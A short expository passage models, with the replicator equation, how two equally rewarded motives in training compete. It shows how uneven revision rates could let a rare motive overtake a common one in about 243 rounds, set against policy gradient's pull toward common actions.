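Leaving out revision can change the predicted winner. Suppose two motives earn the same reward and start with 90 and 10 percent of the influence. Under the replicator equation, their ratio stays at nine to one. If each round of training also revised away 1 percent of the common motive but only 0.1 percent of the rare one, the rare one would catch up after about 243 rounds. Ordinary policy gradient favours common actions, which would work against this, so the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger.
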